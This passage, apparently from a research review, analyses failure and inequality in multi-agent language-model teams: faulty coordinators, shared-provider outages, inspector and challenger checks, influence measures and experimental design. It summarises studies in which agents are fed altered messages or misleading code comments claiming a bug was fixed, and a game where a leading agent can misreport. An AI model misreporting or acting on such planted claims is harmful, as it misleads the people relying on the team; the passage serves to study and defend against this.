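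More importantly, the agent at the top of each hierarchy always worked properly. The 5.5 per cent drop came from a faulty subordinate, so it does not show what happens when the judge fails. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing that in a smaller experiment on 164 coding problems, in which they made the instructing agent faulty instead of the one that carries out the instructions. A two-agent team scored 25.3 per cent with a faulty instructor and 29.3 per cent with a faulty subordinate. A five-agent team scored 22.0 and 26.8 per cent respectively. The faulty instructor did more harm in both teams, but each gap amounts to eight problems or fewer, which could be chance.

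In one example from Huang and colleagues, the agents noticed a bug in uncommented code but accepted the code when a comment beside the bug claimed that someone had already corrected it. Such comments could mislead all six systems. Huang and colleagues varied structure and position but not ability. The faulty agent ran on the same model as the other agents and had either bad instructions or altered messages.

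### What a coordinator catches

A coordinator can also stop other agents' errors, and the group then depends on it for that as well. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model. Each of n agents does one part of a job and gets it wrong with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole. If a coordinator catches each error with probability d, the job fails with probability

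1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If four agents each err 10 per cent of the time and any uncaught error makes the job fail, the job fails in 34 per cent of cases without checking. A coordinator that catches three errors in four reduces this to 10 per cent. If the coordinator stops checking but still combines the answers, the failure rate returns to 34 per cent, even if the team otherwise behaves as before.

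Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with and without a coordinator on six benchmarks, covering web research, finance, planning, office work, software and system administration. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five structures, giving each the same computing budget:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
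- a centralised team, in which a coordinator assigns the work and checks it;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate as equals;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct exchange between workers.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Reasoning turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
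| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues' amplification factor, 17.2 for independent teams, estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on logs of the agents' work. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Single agents already failed at 53 per cent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. By Kim and colleagues' count, failed tasks increased by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. After they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor did not by itself predict performance (p = 0.66).

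Centralised teams completed about 9 percentage points more tasks than independent ones, which fits the idea that checking helps. But decentralised teams, which had no coordinator that could fail, did at least as well in about the same number of turns. A group can apparently get the benefit of checking without depending on one agent. On average, neither centralised nor decentralised teams were clearly better than a single agent, although results varied greatly by task. Coordinated teams did 81 per cent better than single agents in finance but 50 per cent worse in planning, where each step depends on the last.

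These comparisons varied the structure of the teams but not the ability of their members, since every member of a team ran the same model. Kim and colleagues did mix strong and weak models in a side test on web research. In all three companies' model families, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. In the orchestrator experiment on GAIA, however, extra reasoning helped most in the planner, so which position needs the better model probably depends on the task. Neither experiment tested how the remaining agents would perform if one were removed.

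### Equal agents that share a model

Equal capability protects a group less than the five-agent example suggests if the agents are copies of one another. If all five use the same model from the same provider, they all stop when that provider goes down.

Claude failed for many users on a Sunday night in late August 2026. Anthropic's status page showed elevated errors on four of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down?*, and developers who relied on its programming interface posted screenshots of failed requests. One user wrote that the outages kept knocking tasks offline and that people running agents overnight would find the work undone in the morning. Such reports show that agents stopped but don't establish the number affected.

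Using several providers would not always have helped. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude and Grok all had problems, RTTNews reported in *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). The coding service Cursor said its cloud agents and review agents were degraded too, according to Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*. Microsoft's cloud service Azure was failing at the time, which led to speculation about a common cause, but none of the companies had confirmed one. If there was a common cause, teams that had spread their agents across these providers still depended on one underlying service.

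The five-agent example shows how much a shared provider affects the risk of failure. Suppose each agent is down 1 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to its provider, and each provider is also down 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that the group cannot handle its load.

| Group | Providers never fail | All agents share one provider | Each agent has its own provider |
|---|---|---|---|
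| Five equal agents | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| One large and four small | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The objection is largely right. A shared provider makes the equal group fail about eleven times as often, which is slightly more often than an unequal group whose provider never fails. But under the same conditions, the equal group still fails less often than the unequal one. Only the equal group gains from using separate providers, because the unequal group fails whenever the large agent's provider does, whoever supplies the others.

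Copies can also make the same mistake. If five agents each give a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the vote is no more accurate than a single agent. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models in a group reach almost complete consensus and correct hardly any errors, while small models keep more of their independence. Huang and colleagues also saw debating agents that ran on the same model repeat themselves without progress. Planting an obvious error sometimes improved the result, because it broke the loop or prompted a check that found earlier mistakes.

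Mixing models is the natural remedy, but it can lower performance if some of them are weaker. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams. The centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the strong model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger members. These tests measured ordinary performance, not whether a team could survive an outage or a shared mistake. A somewhat lower score might be acceptable in exchange for that resilience.

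### What protection costs

Engineers have long protected distributed systems with redundancy, replication and consensus. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect the same methods to work for teams of language models. The main options for a group that depends on one agent are spare capacity, a stand-in coordinator and independent checking.

Spare capacity protects only against lost capacity, and unequal groups need more of it. To survive the loss of any one agent, a group needs a total capacity of at least its load plus the capacity of its largest member. Five equal agents need 125 units for a load of 100, and they have 150. The unequal group needs 190, which is 40 more than it has. The extra 40 must go to the small agents or to a new agent, since enlarging the large agent would not help. A group that can postpone 40 units of work for a day can do without the extra capacity.

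A stand-in coordinator protects against lost coordination. It needs an up-to-date record of who is doing what, the coordinator's access rights, and a clear rule for taking over, because two coordinators giving conflicting orders may be worse than none. Keeping the record current takes extra messages, and a second agent with full rights gives attackers a second target. The stand-in may not need to be as capable as the original, judging by Kim and colleagues' teams of strong workers under weak coordinators. If the coordinator and the stand-in are each down 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01 per cent of the time. If they share a provider that is down 1 per cent of the time, both are down at least 1 per cent of the time. These figures are calculated, since neither Kim and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues switched off a coordinator and let another agent take over.

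Spare capacity and a stand-in coordinator cannot replace each other. Suppose the agent with a capacity of 90 also assigns the work, and the four small agents cannot do so themselves. When it fails, 40 units of spare capacity raise the remaining total from 60 to 100, but no agent assigns the work. With a stand-in that only coordinates, the group completes 60 units of work without the spare capacity and 100 with it. If the large agent stays online but issues a wrong plan, the spare agents carry it out and the stand-in inherits it.

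Only checking protects against errors, but it takes more turns. In Kim and colleagues' results, the centralised and decentralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. These two structures and the hybrid reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7 per cent, but completed about as many tasks as one agent. The benefit of checking is clearer when an agent is known to be unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested two forms of checking on a linear team of three agents that wrote code. The "Challenger" is an added instruction that lets every agent question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before passing them on.

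| Protection | No faulty agent | Agent with rewritten instructions | Agent with altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together they recovered 96 per cent of the loss in one case and 93 per cent in the other. They may do less well against mistakes that agents make on their own. The experimenters inserted these errors from outside, so another agent running the same model could often recognise them, but it may miss an error that it would have made itself. A checker that runs a different model is more likely to be independent in the way the failure-rate calculation requires.

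The Inspector also creates a new dependence, because every message passes through it. If it goes offline, the team must either stop work or continue without checks. The Challenger avoids adding such a point of failure by spreading the checking across all the agents, and on its own it recovered 83 and 88 per cent of the loss.

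## How to measure inequality, influence and dependence

The claim that inequality harms a group involves three quantities: how unequal the agents are (the supposed cause), how much influence each agent has (the channel through which the cause acts), and what the group loses (the effect). Each needs its own measure because they can vary separately. For example, a weak model that holds the only merge rights has more influence than a strong model whose advice the others ignore.

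### Inequality and capture

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally agents share something, such as computing power. It is the average difference between two agents, divided by twice the mean:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄),

where x_i is the amount agent i has, x̄ is the mean and n is the number of agents. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for markets, is the sum of the squared shares:

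H = Σ s_i².

In the earlier five-agent group with capacities of 90, 15, 15, 15 and 15, the large agent differs from each of the others by 75. Adding up these four differences, with each pair counted twice, gives 600, and dividing by 2 × 25 × 30 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40. The large agent's share of capacity is 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The two measures match here by coincidence and can differ in other groups.

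| Capacities | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents with 30 each | 0 | 0.20 |
| One with 90, four with 15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two with 90, eight with 15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two agents with 75 each | 0 | 0.50 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends on the number of agents as well as on how unequal they are, so two equal agents score higher than the very unequal five. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses percentages, so its maximum is 10,000, and describes markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal agents score 2,000, so this threshold can't distinguish equal small teams from unequal ones. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret. It is 5 for five equal agents and 2.5 for the unequal five. Guo and colleagues used the same formula to count effective cleaners.

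The Gini coefficient has a maximum of 1 − 1/n in a group of n agents, so it reaches only 0.8 when one of five agents has everything. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the coefficient understates inequality in small populations for three common income distributions, and argued that the problem is far more general. A common correction multiplies the coefficient by n/(n − 1), which raises it from 0.40 to 0.50 for the unequal group of five.

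Either measure can describe what agents have or take, but neither can establish resource capture because they don't account for what the other agents need. If the coordinator uses 700 of 1,000 credits and three workers use 100 each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.52 whether or not the workers have enough. An experimenter therefore has to record unmet need too.

A group can divide its payoffs equally and still do badly. SovSim measures payoff equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total payoffs, so four agents that take 30 each and empty the pool in the first round get a perfect score. In OpenCleanup, teams of GPT-6-Sol divided their returns as evenly as teams of Claude Opus 5.5 but earned much less.

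The measure of the group's loss has to match the shared goal. SovSim defines efficiency as the amount the agents take relative to the most they could take sustainably over twelve rounds. Borah found that groups of equal GPT-5 agents had a perfect efficiency of 1.00, while groups of equal GPT-4o agents had only 0.81. But the GPT-4o groups earned more ($1,052 compared with $925) because money left in the pool also adds to earnings. Efficiency therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order if the goal is total earnings.

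### Influence when agents vote

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Suppose the agents vote yes one at a time. The agent whose votes first take the total past the threshold is pivotal. An agent's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which it is pivotal.

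Suppose one agent has 40 votes, four others have 15 each, and a motion needs more than 50 to pass. If the large agent votes first, the total is only 40. If it votes second, third or fourth, the others have cast 15, 30 or 45 votes, and its 40 pass the motion. If it votes last, the others have already passed the motion with 60 votes. The large agent is therefore pivotal in three of the five positions, which gives it 60 per cent of the power with 40 per cent of the votes. Each small agent has 10 per cent of the power.

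If votes were instead proportional to the capacities of 90 and 15, the large agent would have 60 per cent of the votes and all of the power. With two large agents and votes of 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10, each large agent has 30 per cent of the power and each small one has about 13 per cent, more than its 10 per cent of the votes. Shapley and Shubik noted that small voters have this advantage when two large interests are equal in size.

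The index assumes that every voting order is equally likely and that agents vote independently, though copies of one model may not. It gives five agents with 20 votes each equal power, but if three of them always vote the same way, those three decide every majority vote.

It also measures only voting rights, while agents can influence one another's votes by talking. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models from seven families in a task that needed no prior knowledge and had no correct answer. The group's consensus tended towards the opinion of the model with the most parameters, whose influence therefore did not depend on being right. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from the text in front of them, which leads them to amplify the majority view in that text.

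A direct way to measure one agent's influence on another is to compare the second agent's answers before and after it hears from the first. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) does this with a group of just two models, a judge and a peer, over two rounds. It estimates how influence depends on which models are paired, their relative size, and how confident a model is when it works alone.

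An agent's role can affect its influence more than its ability does. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents running on the stronger of two models usually became more central in the message network. But when prompts gave the agents different roles, those in favoured roles could dominate others that ran on a more capable model. An experimenter who records only which agents message each other could therefore mistake the effect of role for the effect of ability.

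### What removing an agent shows

When agents produce something together instead of voting, an experimenter can remove one and see how much less the group produces. Let v(S) be the output of a group S, and let N be the full group. The removal test gives agent i the value

v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, considers smaller groups as well. The agents join one at a time in a random order, and an agent's value is the average amount by which output rises when it joins:

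φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. The Shapley-Shubik index is the special case in which v(S) is 1 if S has enough votes to win and 0 if it does not.

The two methods give very different answers for the groups of five that face a load of 100 units.

| Agent | Loss when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The large agent (capacity 90) | 40 | 68 |
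| Each small agent (capacity 15) | 0 | 8 |
| Each of five equal agents (capacity 30) | 0 | 20 |

Removing one small agent does not reduce output because the others can handle the load. The Shapley value still gives that agent some credit because it would have added output to a smaller group. In the equal group, every agent has a removal loss of zero, but removing two would leave the group 10 units short, so zero losses do not mean that no agent matters. The removal test is the right choice for predicting what happens if one agent fails, and the Shapley value is better for dividing credit among agents that can stand in for one another.

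*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a removal test can miss some or all of an agent's contribution. In one case, the reference method gave three roles 3, 11 and 0 points of credit, while the removal test gave them 0, 8 and 0. If the experimenter adds an identical copy of every agent, removing any single agent causes no loss, because its copy can do the same work.

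Shapley values take more computation than removal tests because they require running many different groups. For n agents, *Agents that Matter* (2026) counts n + 1 groups for removal tests (the full group, and the group without each agent in turn) and 2ⁿ − 1 for exact Shapley values.

| Agents | Groups for removal tests | Groups for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |
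| 20 | 21 | 1,048,575 |

In that paper's experiments, removing agents and running the smaller groups cost $213 for removal tests and $705 for Shapley values on a planning benchmark, and $44 and $145 on a benchmark of office tasks. Having a judge estimate how the smaller groups would have performed cost $3 and $27 on the planning benchmark, but only running those groups can confirm the estimates.

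Averaging over a random sample of orders makes Shapley values practical to compute for medium-sized groups, but it can still be too slow for large ones. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) considered 1,000 random orders for a simulation of 1,000 agents. This would take a million evaluations, each processing every agent, or about a billion operations per run. That was impractical with the study's computing power, even though each operation was simple arithmetic and not a call to a language model.

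The result of any removal test also depends on what, if anything, replaces the agent. The other agents need the chance to reassign its work, because a fixed script that waits for the missing agent would make the group look more dependent than it is. Replacing the agent with a weaker model that has the same position and rights shows how much the group relies on the agent's skill. Removing the agent without a replacement takes away its position as well, so the difference between the two drops in group performance is a rough estimate of how much the position matters.

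### Average and worst-case loss

Let L_i be the fraction of its output that a group loses when agent i fails. If all agents are equally likely to fail, the average of these losses is the expected loss from one failure. The largest is the worst case.

In the unequal group of five, L_i is 40 per cent for the large agent and zero for the others, so the average loss is 8 per cent and the worst is 40. A group that lost 8 per cent whichever agent failed would have the same average without depending heavily on any one agent. The average becomes more misleading as groups grow. If 99 workers are individually dispensable but one coordinator is essential, the average loss is 1 per cent and the worst is 100.

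If agents fail at different rates, weighting each loss by the probability of that failure gives a better forecast than the plain average. The worst case matters more when an attacker can choose which agent to disable, or when even one long outage would be unacceptable. Reporting both figures requires no extra tests, because they come from the same n + 1 groups.

The test should also remove together each set of agents that one fault could disable, such as all those that share a provider, model or password. Removing agents one at a time doesn't show what happens when several fail at once.

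The largest measured loss is also too high on average when measurements are noisy. Suppose removing any one of five agents actually causes no loss, but each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The largest of the five estimates will then average nearly 6 points. An experimenter can avoid this by using one set of runs to find the most important agent and a fresh set to measure the loss from removing it.

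### Why a diversity measure cannot stand in for inequality

Researchers have also developed measures of how differently agents behave. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, designed one for teams of robots that learn by trial and error. It has three steps:

1. Give two agents the same observation. Each agent's program returns a probability for every action it might take.
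2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by moving probability between actions. Average this over the observations that occur when the team is running to get the distance d(i, j) between the agents.
3. Average the distance over all pairs of agents.

System Neural Diversity, or SND, is therefore

SND = 2 Σ_{i<j} d(i, j) / (n(n − 1)).

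System Neural Diversity (SND) is zero when all agents behave identically. It stays the same when new agents differ from the existing ones as much as those differ from one another, but falls when new agents duplicate existing behaviour. Two robots heading for different goals had an SND of 1.49, while eight robots split between the same two goals had an SND of 0.81.

SND can reveal differences between teams that earn the same reward. In one task, two identical robots carried an off-centre load through a gap. The team earned the maximum reward whether the robots shared one learned program or each had its own. With separate programs, the team had a much higher SND and also performed better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the robots' observations.

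But SND does not measure inequality, because d(i, j) equals d(j, i) and so does not show which agent is stronger. Suppose all strong agents behave alike, as do all weak agents, and the distance between the two types is d. A group of one strong agent and four weak ones has an SND of 0.4d, because four of the ten pairs differ, and so does a group of one weak agent and four strong ones. If each strong agent has a capacity of 90 and each weak agent 15, the Gini coefficient is 0.40 for the first group and 0.16 for the second.

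SND measures differences in behaviour, so it can be high for two equally able specialists. It is zero for two agents that would act identically in every situation, even if one has ten times the computing budget. Bettini and colleagues took inspiration from the Gini coefficient, which compares amounts of something rather than behaviours.

A diversity measure is useful for checking whether a change that made a group more unequal also made it more diverse. One such measure, System Neural Diversity (SND), requires agents with the same kinds of observations and actions. For language models, a simpler substitute would be how often two models give different answers to the same questions.

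### Why swapping models is not enough

The simplest experiment replaces one agent in a group of strong agents with a weak one. This makes the group unequal, but it also lowers the group's average ability. If the group then does worse, inequality may not be the cause, because a less able group would be expected to do worse even if all its members were equally able.

In the GovSim groups of Curvo and colleagues, each time GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3, the group became less able to manage the lake. But the gap between the best and worst member was the same in every mix of the two models, so it cannot explain why some mixed groups lasted much longer than others.

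A test of harm is more convincing if it replaces a weak agent with a strong one, because this raises average ability, which should help the group. If the group does worse, lower average ability cannot be the reason.

### An experiment that could show causation

A better design widens the gap in ability between agents while keeping their average ability the same. The experimenter first scores each agent working alone on the kind of task the group will do, then uses these scores to form groups of four. The scores in the table are illustrative.

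| Group | Solo scores | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform medium | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Small gap | 75, 55, 55, 55 | 60 | 20 |
| One strong agent | 90, 50, 50, 50 | 60 | 40 |
| One weak agent | 30, 70, 70, 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Uniform strong | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Uniform weak | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 |

If inequality causes harm, the group's results should get worse from the first row to the third. The fourth row has the same average and gap as the third, but with one weak agent instead of one strong agent. If only the group with one strong agent does badly, the problem is dominance rather than inequality in general.

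The uniform strong group shows how the strong agent behaves among equals. In SovSim, groups made up only of o4-mini agents often let the shared pool collapse, so a mixed group that failed after o4-mini joined might have failed because of how that model behaves in any group, rather than because of unequal capabilities. The uniform weak group sets a minimum for how well weak agents should do in a mixed group. If three weak agents do worse with a strong partner than with a fourth weak one, the strong partner has harmed them.

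When two groups have the same average capability, the one with the wider gap between its strongest and weakest members always has a better best member, a worse worst member, or both. Even if the agents cooperate perfectly, a group with one strong agent should therefore beat a uniform medium group on a task that one good answer solves, and lose to it on a task limited by the weakest member. The experimenter should work out these predictions in advance and look for groups that perform worse than predicted.

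The cleanest way to create a capability gap is to give copies of one model different limits on reasoning, because different models also differ in their habits. The experimenter still has to check that the extra reasoning changed the agents' solo scores by the intended amount.

Positional power needs to vary separately from skill. Each unequal group would play three versions of the game: one with no special seat, one with its most able member in the special seat, and one with a less able member in it. The special seat could carry the king's right to move last and take everything. The uniform groups need only two versions, with and without the seat. The full design has 15 conditions. Comparing them would show whether skill and position together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

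The agents should also rotate through the seats, because speaking order or starting position on a map can affect the result even when the agents have equal rights. With four agents, each should spend a quarter of the runs in each seat.

Several existing experiments meet part of this standard. Borah used the same model in every seat, which isolates the effect of position but doesn't test the effect of ability. Guo and colleagues ran uniform teams for comparison and rotated the seats, but they ran only three episodes, too few for each of the five models to occupy all five seats. Average ability also differed between the teams.

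*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) studied debates between models of unequal ability and measured the gap between them. It used matched questions and included debates between copies of one model. With GPT-OSS-120B as the outside peer, a panel of Llama-70B agents answered 71.7 per cent of 776 questions correctly, 5.7 percentage points below the peer alone. On 13.4 per cent of the questions, this panel finished with a wrong answer although at least one member had started with the right one. A GPT-4.1 panel with the same peer scored 81.3 per cent on 786 questions, 3.6 points above the peer alone. The results therefore depended on which agents received the advice as well as on which agent gave it. At least one comparison in the paper replaces a panel member with a different model, which changes average ability as well as the gap, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

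### How many runs are enough

Five runs per condition, as in SovSim, are enough to establish only very large effects. If a pool survives in all five runs, the true survival rate could still be as low as 48 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence interval. The drop in o3's survival rate from 100 per cent among equals to 40 per cent with a boss could easily be chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). A drop from 100 per cent to zero is much more convincing (p = 0.008). Averages are also imprecise. GPT-4o's pools lasted an average of 8.0 rounds when the king could misreport, but the margin of error was 4.8, so the interval runs from about 3 rounds to more than the game's maximum of 12.

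The table shows roughly how many independent runs each condition needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference in survival rates at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Survival rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 |
| 70% and 60% | 360 |

A continuous outcome such as total earnings usually needs fewer runs. About 16 runs per condition are enough if the difference between conditions is as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 63 if it is half as large. Testing whether an agent's position does more harm when the agent is also strong needs more runs, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. To detect an effect of the same size, each of the four conditions needs twice as many runs.

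These figures are numbers of whole runs. Five runs with four agents and twelve rounds contain 240 choices but only five independent results, because earlier choices in a run affect later ones. The starting conditions also have to vary between runs, or the results may come out alike, as they often did in SovSim. Using the same set of starting conditions for every kind of group makes comparisons more precise. If the results of runs matched in this way have a correlation of 0.5, matching halves the number of runs needed for a continuous outcome.

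Running all 15 conditions 80 times each would take 1,200 runs. A researcher who can do only about 300 would learn more from four conditions with about 75 runs each than from all 15 with 20 runs each. Comparing the uniform medium group, the uniform weak group and the group with one strong agent would test the effect of ability. The fourth condition would give the strong agent the special seat, as a first test of the effect of position.
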